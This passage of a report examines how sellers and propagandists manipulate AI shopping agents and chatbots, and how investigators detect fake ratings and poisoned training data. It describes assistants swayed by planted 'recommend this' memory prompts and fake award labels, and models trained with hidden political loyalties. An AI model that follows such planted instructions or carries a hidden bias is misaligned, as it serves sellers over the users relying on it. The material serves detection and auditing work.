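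| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Overall Pick" (chance was 10%) | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add "Sponsored" (chance was 10%) | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars (chance was 10%) | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | Worth about a doubling of price | Worth about a doubling of price | Worth a 17% higher price |
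| Rewrite the description, average gain | 2.7 points | 5.6 points | 4.8 points |

"Overall Pick" is the shop's own endorsement, so an operator that gave the label to its own brand could strongly influence these agents without reordering the list. Position also mattered, with GPT-4.1 favouring the leftmost column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

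To test the descriptions, the researchers had another AI model rewrite the text for one product of each type, and told it not to invent features. Each shopping agent made 200 choices before the change and 200 after. In 18 of the 24 combinations of agent and product type, the new wording had no statistically significant effect. In the other six, it raised the product's share of choices by 9 to 24 percentage points. A seller can't rely on one rewrite, but could keep trying new wordings until one works.

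False labels in product text can also bias an assistant's advice. In one example from *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), the model DeepSeek-R1 correctly chose the best product based on its construction and thermal properties. When the researchers added counterfeit popularity terms such as "Amazon's Choice" to a worse product, the model switched to that product and used the false terms to justify its choice. This is a single illustrative example, so it doesn't show how often the trick works. A shop could catch it fairly easily by comparing the labels in sellers' text with its own list of awards.

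It's hard to predict which appeals will work. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an experiment with 126,000 conversations in which classic persuasion techniques, including appeals to scarcity, increased three models' compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% on requests that tested their safety rules. But in the mock shop, a low-stock label either had no clear effect or made the agent less likely to buy.

The agents in the mock shop are also 2025 models, and an update to one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the exact figures probably don't hold for current assistants. Sellers still seem to have reason to try to influence assistants' choices, and some sellers are now AI agents. *Toolflation* (2026) put ten seller agents in each of 20 simulated markets, where coding agents running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol chose software tools. It reports that the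 seller agents spontaneously began tailoring their writing to the AI buyers.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Assistants that search the web for news can pick up propaganda, just as a shopping agent picks up sales talk. The best-known example is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, claims in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network writes for chatbots instead of people. It points out that the network published about 3.6 million articles in a year, while one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a meeting there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

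NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It raised each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six of the answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

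Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the figure and the explanation. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, repeating each question from Britain and Switzerland, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Links to Pravda appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, and only four of those used the links to support the claim. All the links appeared in answers to narrow questions about stories that hardly anyone else had reported, and none in answers to broad questions that mainstream news covers thoroughly, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

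Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because they had run into "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and failing to distinguish between claims a chatbot had repeated and claims it had flagged as disinformation.

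Much of the gap between 34% and 5% probably comes from how the two teams asked their questions and scored the answers. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written to make chatbots produce misinformation, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat. The share of answers that linked to Pravda differed much less, at 12% and 8%, though the teams tested different chatbots and Alyukov and colleagues asked for sources. Their neutral questions are a better guide to what an ordinary user would see, but 13 questions asked on one day are a small sample.

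A data void explains why an assistant used a Pravda page, but not why the page was published. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk. This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids without choosing its subjects carefully. The researchers accept that they can't entirely rule out a deliberate campaign. Data voids and a deliberate campaign are compatible explanations, and chatbot answers can't show what the operators intended, so establishing intent requires evidence about the operators themselves.

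A more recent brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), tested assistants on data voids, using questions about stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. These rates are high partly because GDI chose questions that fall into data voids, so they don't show how often users' questions do.

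GDI also tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. Yet about as many answers agreed with the claim in both cases (10 without the block and 13 with it). The sample is too small to prove that blocking doesn't help, but the result fits NewsGuard's warning that the same stories would still reach chatbots from the sources Pravda copies. Claude also sometimes searched without giving citations, so an investigator who counts only the links will miss some of the influence.

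Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many people receive such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced responses about Ukraine a month in the European Union. The research group combined a survey of who uses chatbots for news, the popularity of Ukraine as a search term, and other approximations, so its estimate could be far off. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, another research group, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbot responses in its own tests. But it said that limited access to data made it impossible to tell whether anyone was manipulating chatbots on a large scale.

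### Where search optimisation ends

For decades, website owners have adjusted their pages to suit search engines. Euronews (2026) reports that an industry now offers to do the same for chatbots, under the name generative engine optimisation. Its defenders can fairly argue that an assistant can recommend only what it can find and read, so a clear, accurate page helps the customer as well as the seller. A small firm can also argue that famous brands already have an advantage because they appear so often in the model's training data. Even the "Summarize with AI" prompts have a partial defence, since the user chose to click, the request is visible in the web address, and CSO Online describes the technique as currently legal.

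Microsoft compares these prompts to adware, software that keeps showing people advertisements they never agreed to. The user asked for a summary of one page, and the company behind the prompt used that request to influence later conversations about other things. Users may be able to see the prompt's text, but people seldom check what an AI answer is based on. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked 900 Americans' browsing for a month and found that they clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with Google's AI summaries. This doesn't prove that they believed the summaries, but few of them would have noticed a bad source.

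A sensible line between marketing and tampering is whether a seller tells an assistant about a product or tells it what to do. If a seller truthfully writes that a mousepad is washable, this is ordinary marketing, even if the seller chose the wording to please an AI, because a shopper can read the same sentence and judge it. An instruction to recommend the mousepad first is tampering, because it gives a shopper no information and works only if the assistant mistakes the seller's wish for the user's. A false award is also tampering, although it contains no command, because it would deceive a human reader too. Pravda's false stories are tampering for the same reason, whoever they were written for.

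This test doesn't settle every case. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) trained a model to rewrite the short descriptions shown in search results so that an AI summary would select them. The model turned a dull Walmart listing for Starbucks gift cards into a promise of "fantastic, easily-available" ones. The title and web address still affected the selection, so rewording had a limited effect. Both versions give a shopper about the same information, so if the AI selects the second, it does so because of the tone. The seller has told no serious lie, and the assistant's developer is better placed to fix this sensitivity to tone. But a seller who knows that the extra sales come only from this weakness, and keeps the wording for that reason, is close to deliberately biasing the assistant.

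Sellers could resolve the problem with the summary buttons by disclosing on each button that it also asks the assistant to remember the company. Anyone who clicked would then have agreed to this. But sellers have little reason to disclose it voluntarily, since all three agents in the mock shop were less likely to buy a product once it was labeled "Sponsored".

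## Searching the training data for tampering

An investigator who has a recommender's training data can search it for planted material. The data for a shop's recommender is the table of ratings, with dates and account records, while a language model's data includes the training text, example answers and preference judgements. The search can find only bias that came in through the data, not a preference written into the ranking rules or the operator's instructions.

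The first step is to copy the data as it was when the system was trained and record a hash of the copy. Operators routinely delete accounts and correct records, and investigators can't explain last month's ranking from a table that has been cleaned since.

### Ratings far from the average

A fake account usually has to rate its target higher than real customers do, so the oldest checks measure how far an account's ratings are from everyone else's. One common measure is called Rating Deviation from Mean Agreement, or RDMA. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015), which feeds twelve such measures into a single model, writes it as a formula that comes to this in words:

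RDMA = (sum of |account's rating − item's average| ÷ item's number of ratings, over all items the account rated) ÷ (number of items the account rated)

Dividing by the item's number of ratings gives a disagreement about an obscure item more weight than one about a bestseller. Suppose a kettle has 10 ratings that average 2.4 stars. A fake account gives it 5 stars and rates three bestsellers, each with 1,000 ratings, one star away from their averages. The account's RDMA is (2.6 ÷ 10 + 3 × 1 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 4, or 0.066. An honest customer who rated the bestsellers the same way but gave the kettle 2 stars scores 0.011.

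A fake account can lower its score by rating more bestsellers. If it rates 40 instead of three, its score falls to 0.007, below the honest customer's. A large attack can also make an honest customer look like the manipulator. If 30 fake accounts give the kettle 5 stars alongside the ten original ratings, the average rises to 4.35. Each fake rating is then only 0.65 stars from the average, while the customer who gave 2 stars is 2.35 away. Investigators can avoid this problem by calculating the averages only from ratings made before the suspected attack, if they can guess when it began. RDMA also flags honest people with unusual opinions about items few others have rated.

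### Accounts that are too alike

Attackers who need many fake accounts often generate them from one template, so another check is to search for near-duplicate accounts. Comparing raw rating histories works poorly because most pairs of accounts have rated few of the same items, and random filler ratings make even two fakes from the same template look different.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, condenses the table first. It finds the combination of items that accounts for the most variation between users, then the combination that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. On a film site, the first might separate fans of action films from fans of romances, and the second fans of old films from fans of new ones. Keeping the first 50 combinations reduces a row of 4,000 possible ratings to 50 numbers. Accounts made from the same recipe tend to end up very close together, because the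 random differences between them lie mostly in the discarded combinations. The software then measures how similar each pair of accounts is and flags the pairs above a threshold.

*Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) flags an account only if its ratings correlate very highly with those of many others, since two real people can have nearly the same tastes. It warns that a low threshold catches genuine users. Comparing every pair of accounts is also a problem on a large site, because a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. One shortcut is to compare only the accounts that rated the same suspicious item.

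These checks need no labelled examples of past attacks, which is their main attraction. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, objected that the detectors of the time had low precision and needed a lot of training data, and proposed simpler statistical methods. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, reports that one of their successors, PCA-VarSelect, performs well. It did much worse when Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, tested it on film ratings with six kinds of fake profile. It caught 53% of the random fakes and 75% of the bandwagon fakes, but none from the four newer attacks, which use machine learning to design the profiles. It also flagged 16% to 17% of the genuine users.

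Fake accounts can avoid resembling one another by imitating real customers. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, tested fakes that copied a real user's history and added one to three target items. Their detectors used the 64 numbers that a recommender had learned for each user. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest user, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On film ratings, the detectors scored between 0.94 and 1.00 against more conventional fakes and between 0.48 and 0.51 against the copies. One detector's probabilities were also off by an average of 37 percentage points for the copies, compared with less than one point for the easiest attack. The drop in AUROC was smaller on musical instruments and smallest on DVD reviews.

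The recommender had learned its 64 numbers from which items people rated, ignoring the ratings themselves, and had smoothed away the small difference between a copy and its original. Swarup and colleagues prove that no detector can beat chance if it works from a summary that omits the only feature that distinguishes the fakes.

A much cruder check on the raw table did better. For each pair of accounts, it divides the number of items both have rated by the number that either has rated. A copy of a 40-item history with two targets added scores 40 ÷ 42, or 0.95, against its original, far above the score for most pairs of unrelated accounts. Ranking accounts by their closest match gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, but an average precision of only 0.50 to 0.57, so roughly half of the accounts it flagged were honest. One likely reason is that the copy and the original get the same score when compared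 with each other, so the check flags both. The dates of the ratings should usually show which history came first.

### Bursts and groups

An attacker who wants quick results adds many ratings in a short time. *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm* (2019) uses this to find when an attack happened. It applies a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a noisy quantity and predicting its next value, so an unexpected jump stands out. If the kettle's average rating stays near 2.4 for a year and reaches 4.35 over one weekend, the investigator can start with the accounts that rated it that weekend.

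A burst of ratings can have an innocent cause, such as a price cut, a mention on television or the repair of a known fault. It helps to check whether the new raters bought the kettle and whether similar products had a burst at the same time. An attacker can avoid a burst by spreading the ratings over months, but this delays the benefit and means keeping the accounts active.

Group detection looks for accounts that act together, even if each one seems normal alone. The software typically links accounts that rate the same items, then searches the resulting network for unusually dense clusters. Real groups, such as a class that reads the same set books, also form dense clusters. How well a detector works depends heavily on the attack. In the SemanticShield tests on film ratings, a group detector called GAGE caught every fake account from bandwagon attacks and none from random attacks. Another,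 DGA-MFCA, caught every fake from one machine-learning attack with no false alarms, but only 10% of those from another. An investigator doesn't know which attack took place, so running several detectors is safer than picking the one with the best published score.

Newer detectors combine the signals. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) feeds a single model the network of users, reviews and items, the text of the reviews, and the time between each user's reviews. The paper reports an average F1 of 0.87 across five attacks and four datasets. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When a language-model agent generated the fake users' histories and reviews, the reported F1 was 0.825, with a false-positive rate below 4.5%.

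The 4.5% false-positive rate and the average F1 score are hard to reconcile at the lowest share of fakes tested, five for every 1,000 genuine users. At that share, a 4.5% rate would produce 45 false alarms for every five fakes, so F1 could not exceed about 0.18. Either the true false-positive rate was far lower or fakes made up much more of the data behind the average F1. F1 scores from tests with different shares of fakes aren't comparable, and a site with few fakes should expect a lower score than the published one.

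### Reading a history for sense

The checks so far treat items as columns in a table and don't use their titles. A person reading the titles might notice that an account had bought baby clothes, welding gloves and six obscure phone cases, with nothing to connect them. SemanticShield, published in September 2025, uses a language model to look for such unrelated purchases.

The method works in two stages. The first uses statistics that take little compute to pick out accounts that closely resemble another account after PCA, or that choose an unusually high share of unpopular items, and treats the rest as genuine. The second uses a language model, which takes the titles and descriptions of everything a suspect account has chosen, along with background on how real users of the site behave, and classifies the history as genuine or fake. Li and colleagues first used Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose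 model, for the second stage. They then fine-tuned a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, rewarding correct verdicts and penalising a missed fake more than a false alarm.

They tested it on about a million film ratings from 6,040 users, a news dataset with 50,000 readers, and Amazon clothing data from the 10,560 most active customers. They set the number of fake users at 1% of the number of genuine users. The table gives the average over six attacks, with recall first and the false-positive rate second. CBS is an older method that treats accounts as more suspicious when they share behaviour with other suspicious accounts.

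| Detector | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21% / 17% | 34% / 44% | 26% / 32% |
| GAGE | 40% / 25% | 83% / 5% | 89% / 6% |
| DGA-MFCA | 59% / 10% | 81% / 17% | 65% / 8% |
| CBS | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, two stages | 93% / 0.7% | 86% / 1.0% | 92% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

SemanticShield's scores are very high, but its training data included fakes from the same six attacks on the same three datasets. The row for Llama, which had no such training, is probably a better guide to how a detector would perform against an unfamiliar attack. SemanticShield still caught between 97% and 100% of the fakes from two attacks that it had not seen in training. The tests were also small. The recall figures move in steps of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 fakes per test, so the 99% for news probably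 means that it missed two fakes out of 360.

None of the eight attacks copied a real customer's history. The first stage would probably flag such a copy because it resembles the original, but the language model would then be given a real person's history with one or two additions, which might contain nothing odd. Sellers also write many of the titles and descriptions given to the model, so they could try to influence its output.

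The *TH-GNN* paper reports an F1 of only 0.716 for SemanticShield on the fakes from a language-model agent. But it describes SemanticShield as a program that compares the wording of a user's reviews with that of typical users' reviews. The original SemanticShield works differently, so the low score may be for a different detector.

### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

If fake accounts are rare, even a good detector can flag more honest users than fakes. On a hypothetical site with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are fake, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of honest users would flag 4,750 fakes and 19,900 honest users.

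| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Honest | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,650 | 975,350 | 1,000,000 |

precision = 4,750 ÷ (4,750 + 19,900) = 19%

About four out of five flagged accounts are honest. The detector still classifies 979,850 accounts correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate.

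Perfect recall would raise the precision only to 20%, but cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 70%. The false-positive rate is therefore the first thing to check when choosing a detector. SemanticShield had a rate of 0.51% in its test on clothing. If that rate held outside the test, about half of the accounts it flagged on this site would be fake. Precision is lower when the attack is smaller. If a shop with 20,000 customers has ten fake accounts, a detector with a 2% false-positive rate also flags about 400 honest customers, so only about 2% of the flagged accounts are fake.

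### Working through the list

The list is more useful as a set of accounts to investigate than as a set to delete. Deleting all 24,650 accounts would throw out the opinions of 19,900 real people, probably including many with unusual tastes.

Sorting the flagged accounts by item is a good start, because fake accounts concentrate on their target, whereas honest users flagged by mistake tend to be scattered across the catalogue. In the example, the detector flags 2.5% of all accounts, so a kettle with 150 ratings should have about four flagged raters. If it has 60, the kettle is worth investigating, even though some of the 60 are probably innocent.

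A second check that uses different evidence can shorten the list considerably. Suppose the first detector used only the ratings, and a second one uses registration and payment records. If the second also has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, about 4,510 fakes and 400 honest accounts remain, and the precision rises to 92%. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but students who share a campus network may also share tastes, which could lead both detectors to flag them.

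Staff should then examine a random sample of the flagged accounts by hand, because the detector's precision on this site may differ from the published figure. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain about 39 fakes. Recall is much harder to estimate this way. Only one in about 3,900 unflagged accounts is fake, so a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. Testers usually add their own fake accounts to a copy of the data instead and count how many the detector finds, but this measures recall only for the kinds of attack they thought of.

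To test whether the flagged accounts affected the rankings, the operator can retrain a copy of the recommender without them and see which items fall. Removing any 24,650 accounts would change the rankings somewhat, so the operator should also retrain a copy without the same number of randomly chosen accounts. An item that falls only when the flagged accounts are removed may have benefited from the tampering. This doesn't identify the attacker, because a competitor could buy obviously fake praise for the kettle to get its maker into trouble.

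### Language-model training data

Training text has no star ratings to compare, but another language model can read it. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the training data for some of their loyal models. To make that data, they had added conversations designed to teach the loyalty to ordinary chatbot conversations, in three different proportions. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mix and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate how concerning each one was as training data, on a scale from 1 to 5. They didn't mention the politician or the possibility of a hidden loyalty in the request, so the method doesn't depend on guessing the beneficiary.

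The paper gives the number of poisoned conversations among those with the top rating, but not the number in each sample, so recall here is estimated from the share of the data that is poisoned. If that share is 12.5%, a sample of 100 should contain about 12.5 poisoned conversations. Finding five of them with the top rating then implies a recall of 5 ÷ 12.5, or 40%. The ranges below are standard 95% intervals for the precision.

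| Poisoned share of the data | Rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision | Range | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 36% to 92% | 40% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 23% to 88% | 48% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 6% to 79% | 32% |

The counts are so small that one more poisoned conversation given the top rating in the last mix would have raised precision from 33% to 50%. The ranges overlap so much that the decline from 71% to 33% could be chance, although precision should fall as poison gets rarer. The recall figures are even less reliable, because the samples may not have contained the expected number of poisoned conversations. The monitor found one in the last sample, which should have had about three. Its recall would be 100% if the sample had only that one, but 17% if it had six.

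Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring reliably finds poisoned examples, but 15 flagged conversations are too few to support that. They also argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is fair, because somebody can read a handful of conversations in an hour, and Lamerton and Roger's tests of the finished models from the outside found very little. However, the monitor also gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in every sample, and it would probably have flagged about two in a completely clean dataset. A flag alone therefore doesn't show tampering, and somebody has to read the conversation to check.

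If a smaller share of the data were poisoned, the monitor's false alarms would outnumber its correct detections. Taken together, the three samples imply that it catches about 41% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags about 2% of harmless ones. The earlier experiment that turned a model against Joe Biden used 52 poisoned examples out of 52,000. At those rates, the monitor would flag about 21 of the 52, along with more than 1,000 harmless examples.

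It might not even find 21. Lamerton and Roger's poison was conspicuous, since it included an assistant encouraging political violence. A monitor looking for concerning conversations would have no reason to flag an example answer that politely recommends one brand of mattress. Such a bias is easier to detect by counting how often each brand appears in the example answers and how often the judges preferred an answer that mentions it. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that some poisoned data passes such filters altogether, citing the February 2026 paper *Phantom Transfer*.

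When a search finds a convincing case, the next step is to look for other examples from the same supplier, from the same upload or about the same brand. This requires a record of where each example came from.

### Records of where the data came from

A provenance record lists each file or example's source, the date it was collected, and everyone who changed it afterwards. It can help reviewers find poisoned examples that look normal and so pass the content checks. If one contractor's answers favour a certain mattress in 30% of cases and everyone else's do so in 5%, comparing contractors reveals the difference even though each answer reads well. Without the record, reviewers can't group the answers by contractor and see only the overall average.

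A signed dataset adds proof that nobody has altered the files. The supplier computes a hash of each example and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list came from the holder of the secret key, then recompute the hashes and compare them with the list. If somebody at the developer had swapped the 52 Biden examples into a signed set of 52,000, the check would find 52 mismatches and show where they were. A single hash for the whole file would show only that something had changed.

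A signature, like the hash of a saved model, can't reveal tampering that happened before it was made. If the supplier's own staff had written the 52 examples before the signing, every hash would still match. Someone who steals the secret key can also sign anything, and a dishonest insider can write a false record. Provenance checks therefore work best against tampering between the supplier and the training run, and least well against a dishonest supplier.

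Public web text is harder to authenticate because its millions of authors don't sign it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so two developers who download the pages on the same list a year apart can get different text. If the list is published with a hash of each page, the second developer can discard pages that have changed, though this also removes pages with harmless updates. A dataset's records can show that a page praising a mattress came from a certain site on a certain day, but not who paid for the praise.

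For ratings, the nearest equivalent is a record that links each rating to a purchase. This makes fake accounts more expensive, because someone has to buy the kettle through each one, but the maker can refund the money. The shop's records would then show a genuine purchase, and the refund would appear only in the maker's accounts.

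## Testing recommendations from the outside

Customers, journalists and most researchers can't get a recommender's training data or code. They can still run a black-box test, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs. The tester asks the system questions or opens accounts on it, then counts what it recommends. Unlike a search of the training data, a black-box test can reveal a skew from any source, but it reveals little about who caused it.

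### Designing the comparison

Suppose a purchasing manager suspects that a chat assistant favours Aldermere, a fictional supplier of payroll software. Before collecting any answers, the manager should write down a hypothesis, for example that the assistant names Aldermere as its first choice for firms with fewer than 50 staff more often than the baseline does. The manager then can't change the market, the customers or the definition of a recommendation to suit the answers.

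The manager then writes pairs of queries that differ in one respect. If an older version of the assistant is the baseline, the manager asks both versions the same questions. With only one version, the manager can paste in descriptions of four products and swap the names on two of them in half of the queries. If the assistant picks the same name after the swap, the description can't be the reason, though Aldermere's reputation still could be.

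The manager should randomize the order of the products and when each version of a question is sent. Otherwise, a preference for the first item on a list, or an update to the assistant halfway through the test, could look like a preference for Aldermere. The manager should ask each question in a new conversation with memory switched off, and save the whole answer with its date. Whoever classifies the answers shouldn't know which version of the question produced them.

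Feeds that adapt to each user require test accounts, which researchers call sock puppets. Two real people's feeds are hard to compare because the people differ both in who they are and in what they click on. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated the two on X. They wrote 14 personas based on census and survey data and gave each one 80 accounts. A language model ran every account and decided from the persona's description whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The researchers randomly assigned each persona's accounts to a baseline profile or to one of three others, which changed only the age, gender or location that X could see. For each persona, they calculated:

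effect of the attribute = average result with the changed profile − average result with the baseline profile

Both groups of accounts follow the same rules of behaviour, so any difference in their recommendations must come from the changed attribute or from chance. Chance can have a large effect, because one early like can lead two otherwise identical accounts to get different recommendations. Comparing a single pair of accounts therefore can't show whether the attribute caused the difference.

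It also helps to check that the platform has picked up the profile the tester intended. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) did this for 25 accounts with assigned political leanings by looking at about 60 recommended videos per account. The study dropped accounts that still failed after retraining. Without this check, finding no difference between the accounts' comment sections might mean only that TikTok had not inferred the accounts' politics. The check suits a study of comments, but in a study of the feed it could hide the bias. If a platform withheld left-leaning videos, the left-leaning accounts would fail the check and be dropped.

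### How many queries to ask

Suppose the baseline recommends Aldermere in 25% of answers, and the manager wants to be able to detect a rise to 35%. The usual standards are 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of queries to each version is:

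queries = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. This gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.01, or about 325. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 329, so 330 is a sensible choice. The manager would expect about 83 recommendations of Aldermere from the baseline and 116 from the suspect version.

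With 30 queries to each version, the manager would detect the same rise about 13% of the time. Detecting small skews takes far more queries, about 1,250 per version for a rise from 25% to 30% and about 7,500 for a rise from 25% to 27%. Two extra percentage points could be worth a lot to a seller if millions of people use the assistant.

A tester who doesn't know the beneficiary may check every vendor in the market. If there are 100 vendors and the assistant favours none of them, testing each at 5% significance will still produce about five false alarms. The tester can divide the 5% by 100 and test each vendor at 0.05% significance, which raises the number of queries from about 330 to about 775. Alternatively, the tester can retest only the flagged vendors with new queries, which would leave an average of 0.25 false alarms. A vendor that the assistant does favour would be flagged in both rounds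 64% of the time, or more often if the second round is larger.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If the manager writes ten questions and asks each one 33 times, the 330 answers contain less information than 330 different questions would, because answers to the same question tend to agree. Statisticians adjust for this as follows:

effective number = total answers ÷ [1 + (answers per question − 1) × correlation between answers to the same question]

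With a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same question, the 330 answers provide only as much information as 330 ÷ 7.4, or about 45, independent answers. Using more questions with fewer repeats of each would fix this without collecting more answers.

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show how badly it can mislead to treat repeated measurements of the same account as independent. They tested the claim that TikTok "shadow bans" one side of political disputes, meaning that it secretly reduces how many people see that side's posts, which platforms deny doing. They recorded views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April 2026, producing 556,946 measurements. When they treated every measurement as independent, the difference in views per follower between the two sides appeared to have odds of less than 1 in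 10^140 of arising by chance. The difference disappeared when they used one figure per account.

The hourly counts for one video are almost the same measurement repeated, and videos from one account share an audience. The sides also differed in more than politics, since the side that seemed suppressed had larger accounts and, in the Israel/Palestine dispute, posted mostly in Arabic. The account-level test was strong enough to find that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more reactions per view. But the researchers chose the accounts by hand, and a test of 67 accounts can't rule out a small effect or the demotion of individual posts.

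### A test based on disappointed users

When every user gets different recommendations, there may be no baseline list to compare them with. *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations* (Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues, 2015) proposes a test that needs only a group of users who report whether each recommendation satisfied them.

Suppose two shops each give ten recommendations to each of 100 users, and at both shops 200 of the 1,000 recommendations disappoint. Both have an 80% satisfaction rate, so comparing averages doesn't distinguish them. But at the first shop no product disappointed more than two people, while at the second, five products account for 120 of the 200 disappointments. Random mistakes rarely concentrate on so few products, but a shop that pushes five products on everyone would produce this pattern.

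Krishnasamy and colleagues define two kinds of engine, objective and biased, to work out how much concentration is too much. An objective engine estimates how much each user would like each item, with errors that are independent across users, items and time. It then picks items at random, giving each item at least as high a chance as any item it estimates the user would like less. A biased engine has a small pool of favoured items. It recommends an item from this pool with a fixed probability, called the bias probability, and can otherwise behave like an objective engine. Neither kind recommends the same item to a user twice.

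These rules limit how often an objective engine can recommend a bad item. Suppose 1,000 items in the catalogue would satisfy Ana and the engine's estimates are accurate. In the first round each of the 1,000 has at least as high a chance as any disappointing item, so the disappointing item's chance can't exceed 1 in 1,000. By the tenth round the engine has used up nine items, and the limit is 1 in 991. For 100 users like Ana, ten rounds and any ten items chosen in advance:

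expected disappointments ≤ 100 × 10 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/991) ≈ 10

The testers don't choose the ten items in advance, however. They pick the worst ten after seeing the results, and in a large catalogue some ten items will look bad by chance. The threshold therefore has to be well above 10. The less strict of two thresholds in the paper is the number that satisfies this equation, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

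threshold × [ln(threshold ÷ expected) − 1] + expected = (rounds + ½) × ln(items in the catalogue)

For a catalogue of 10,000 items, the threshold after ten rounds is about 80.

After each round, the testers count how many users each item has disappointed so far. They add up the largest counts (one after the first round, two after the second, and so on) and call the engine biased if the total reaches that round's threshold. After ten rounds, the ten largest counts add up to at most 20 at the first shop and at least 120 at the second, so the testers call the second shop's engine biased.

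The result depends heavily on how many items would satisfy each user. If only 100 would, an objective engine could produce about 105 disappointments on ten items, the threshold rises to about 277, and the second shop escapes detection. In the original example, the second shop would also escape detection under the stricter threshold of about 234, which allows for errors in the engine's estimates.

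Krishnasamy and colleagues prove that, with the stricter threshold, the chance of wrongly flagging an objective engine as biased is at most 2 × rounds ÷ √(items in the catalogue). For ten rounds, this limit is 20% with 10,000 items and 2% with a million. The proof assumes that the testers know the users' opinions of every item and how accurate the engine's estimates are, which they normally would not. The chance of missing a biased engine shrinks exponentially as the number of users times the bias probability grows, provided that there are at least as many rounds as favoured items, the bias is frequent enough, and few users like the favoured items.

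In simulations with Amazon and film ratings, false positives were close to zero. The test needed about 70 users with the looser threshold, and 100 with the stricter one, to catch engines that took 35% to 45% of their recommendations from a pool of eight items. A test based on average satisfaction did worse. When it was calibrated for an engine that made 10% of its recommendations at random to learn about users' tastes, it wrongly flagged an honest engine that made 20% at random. The simulated biases were heavy, though, and an algorithm had filled in most of the "true" ratings, so the results don't show that the test would catch a subtle bias on a real site.

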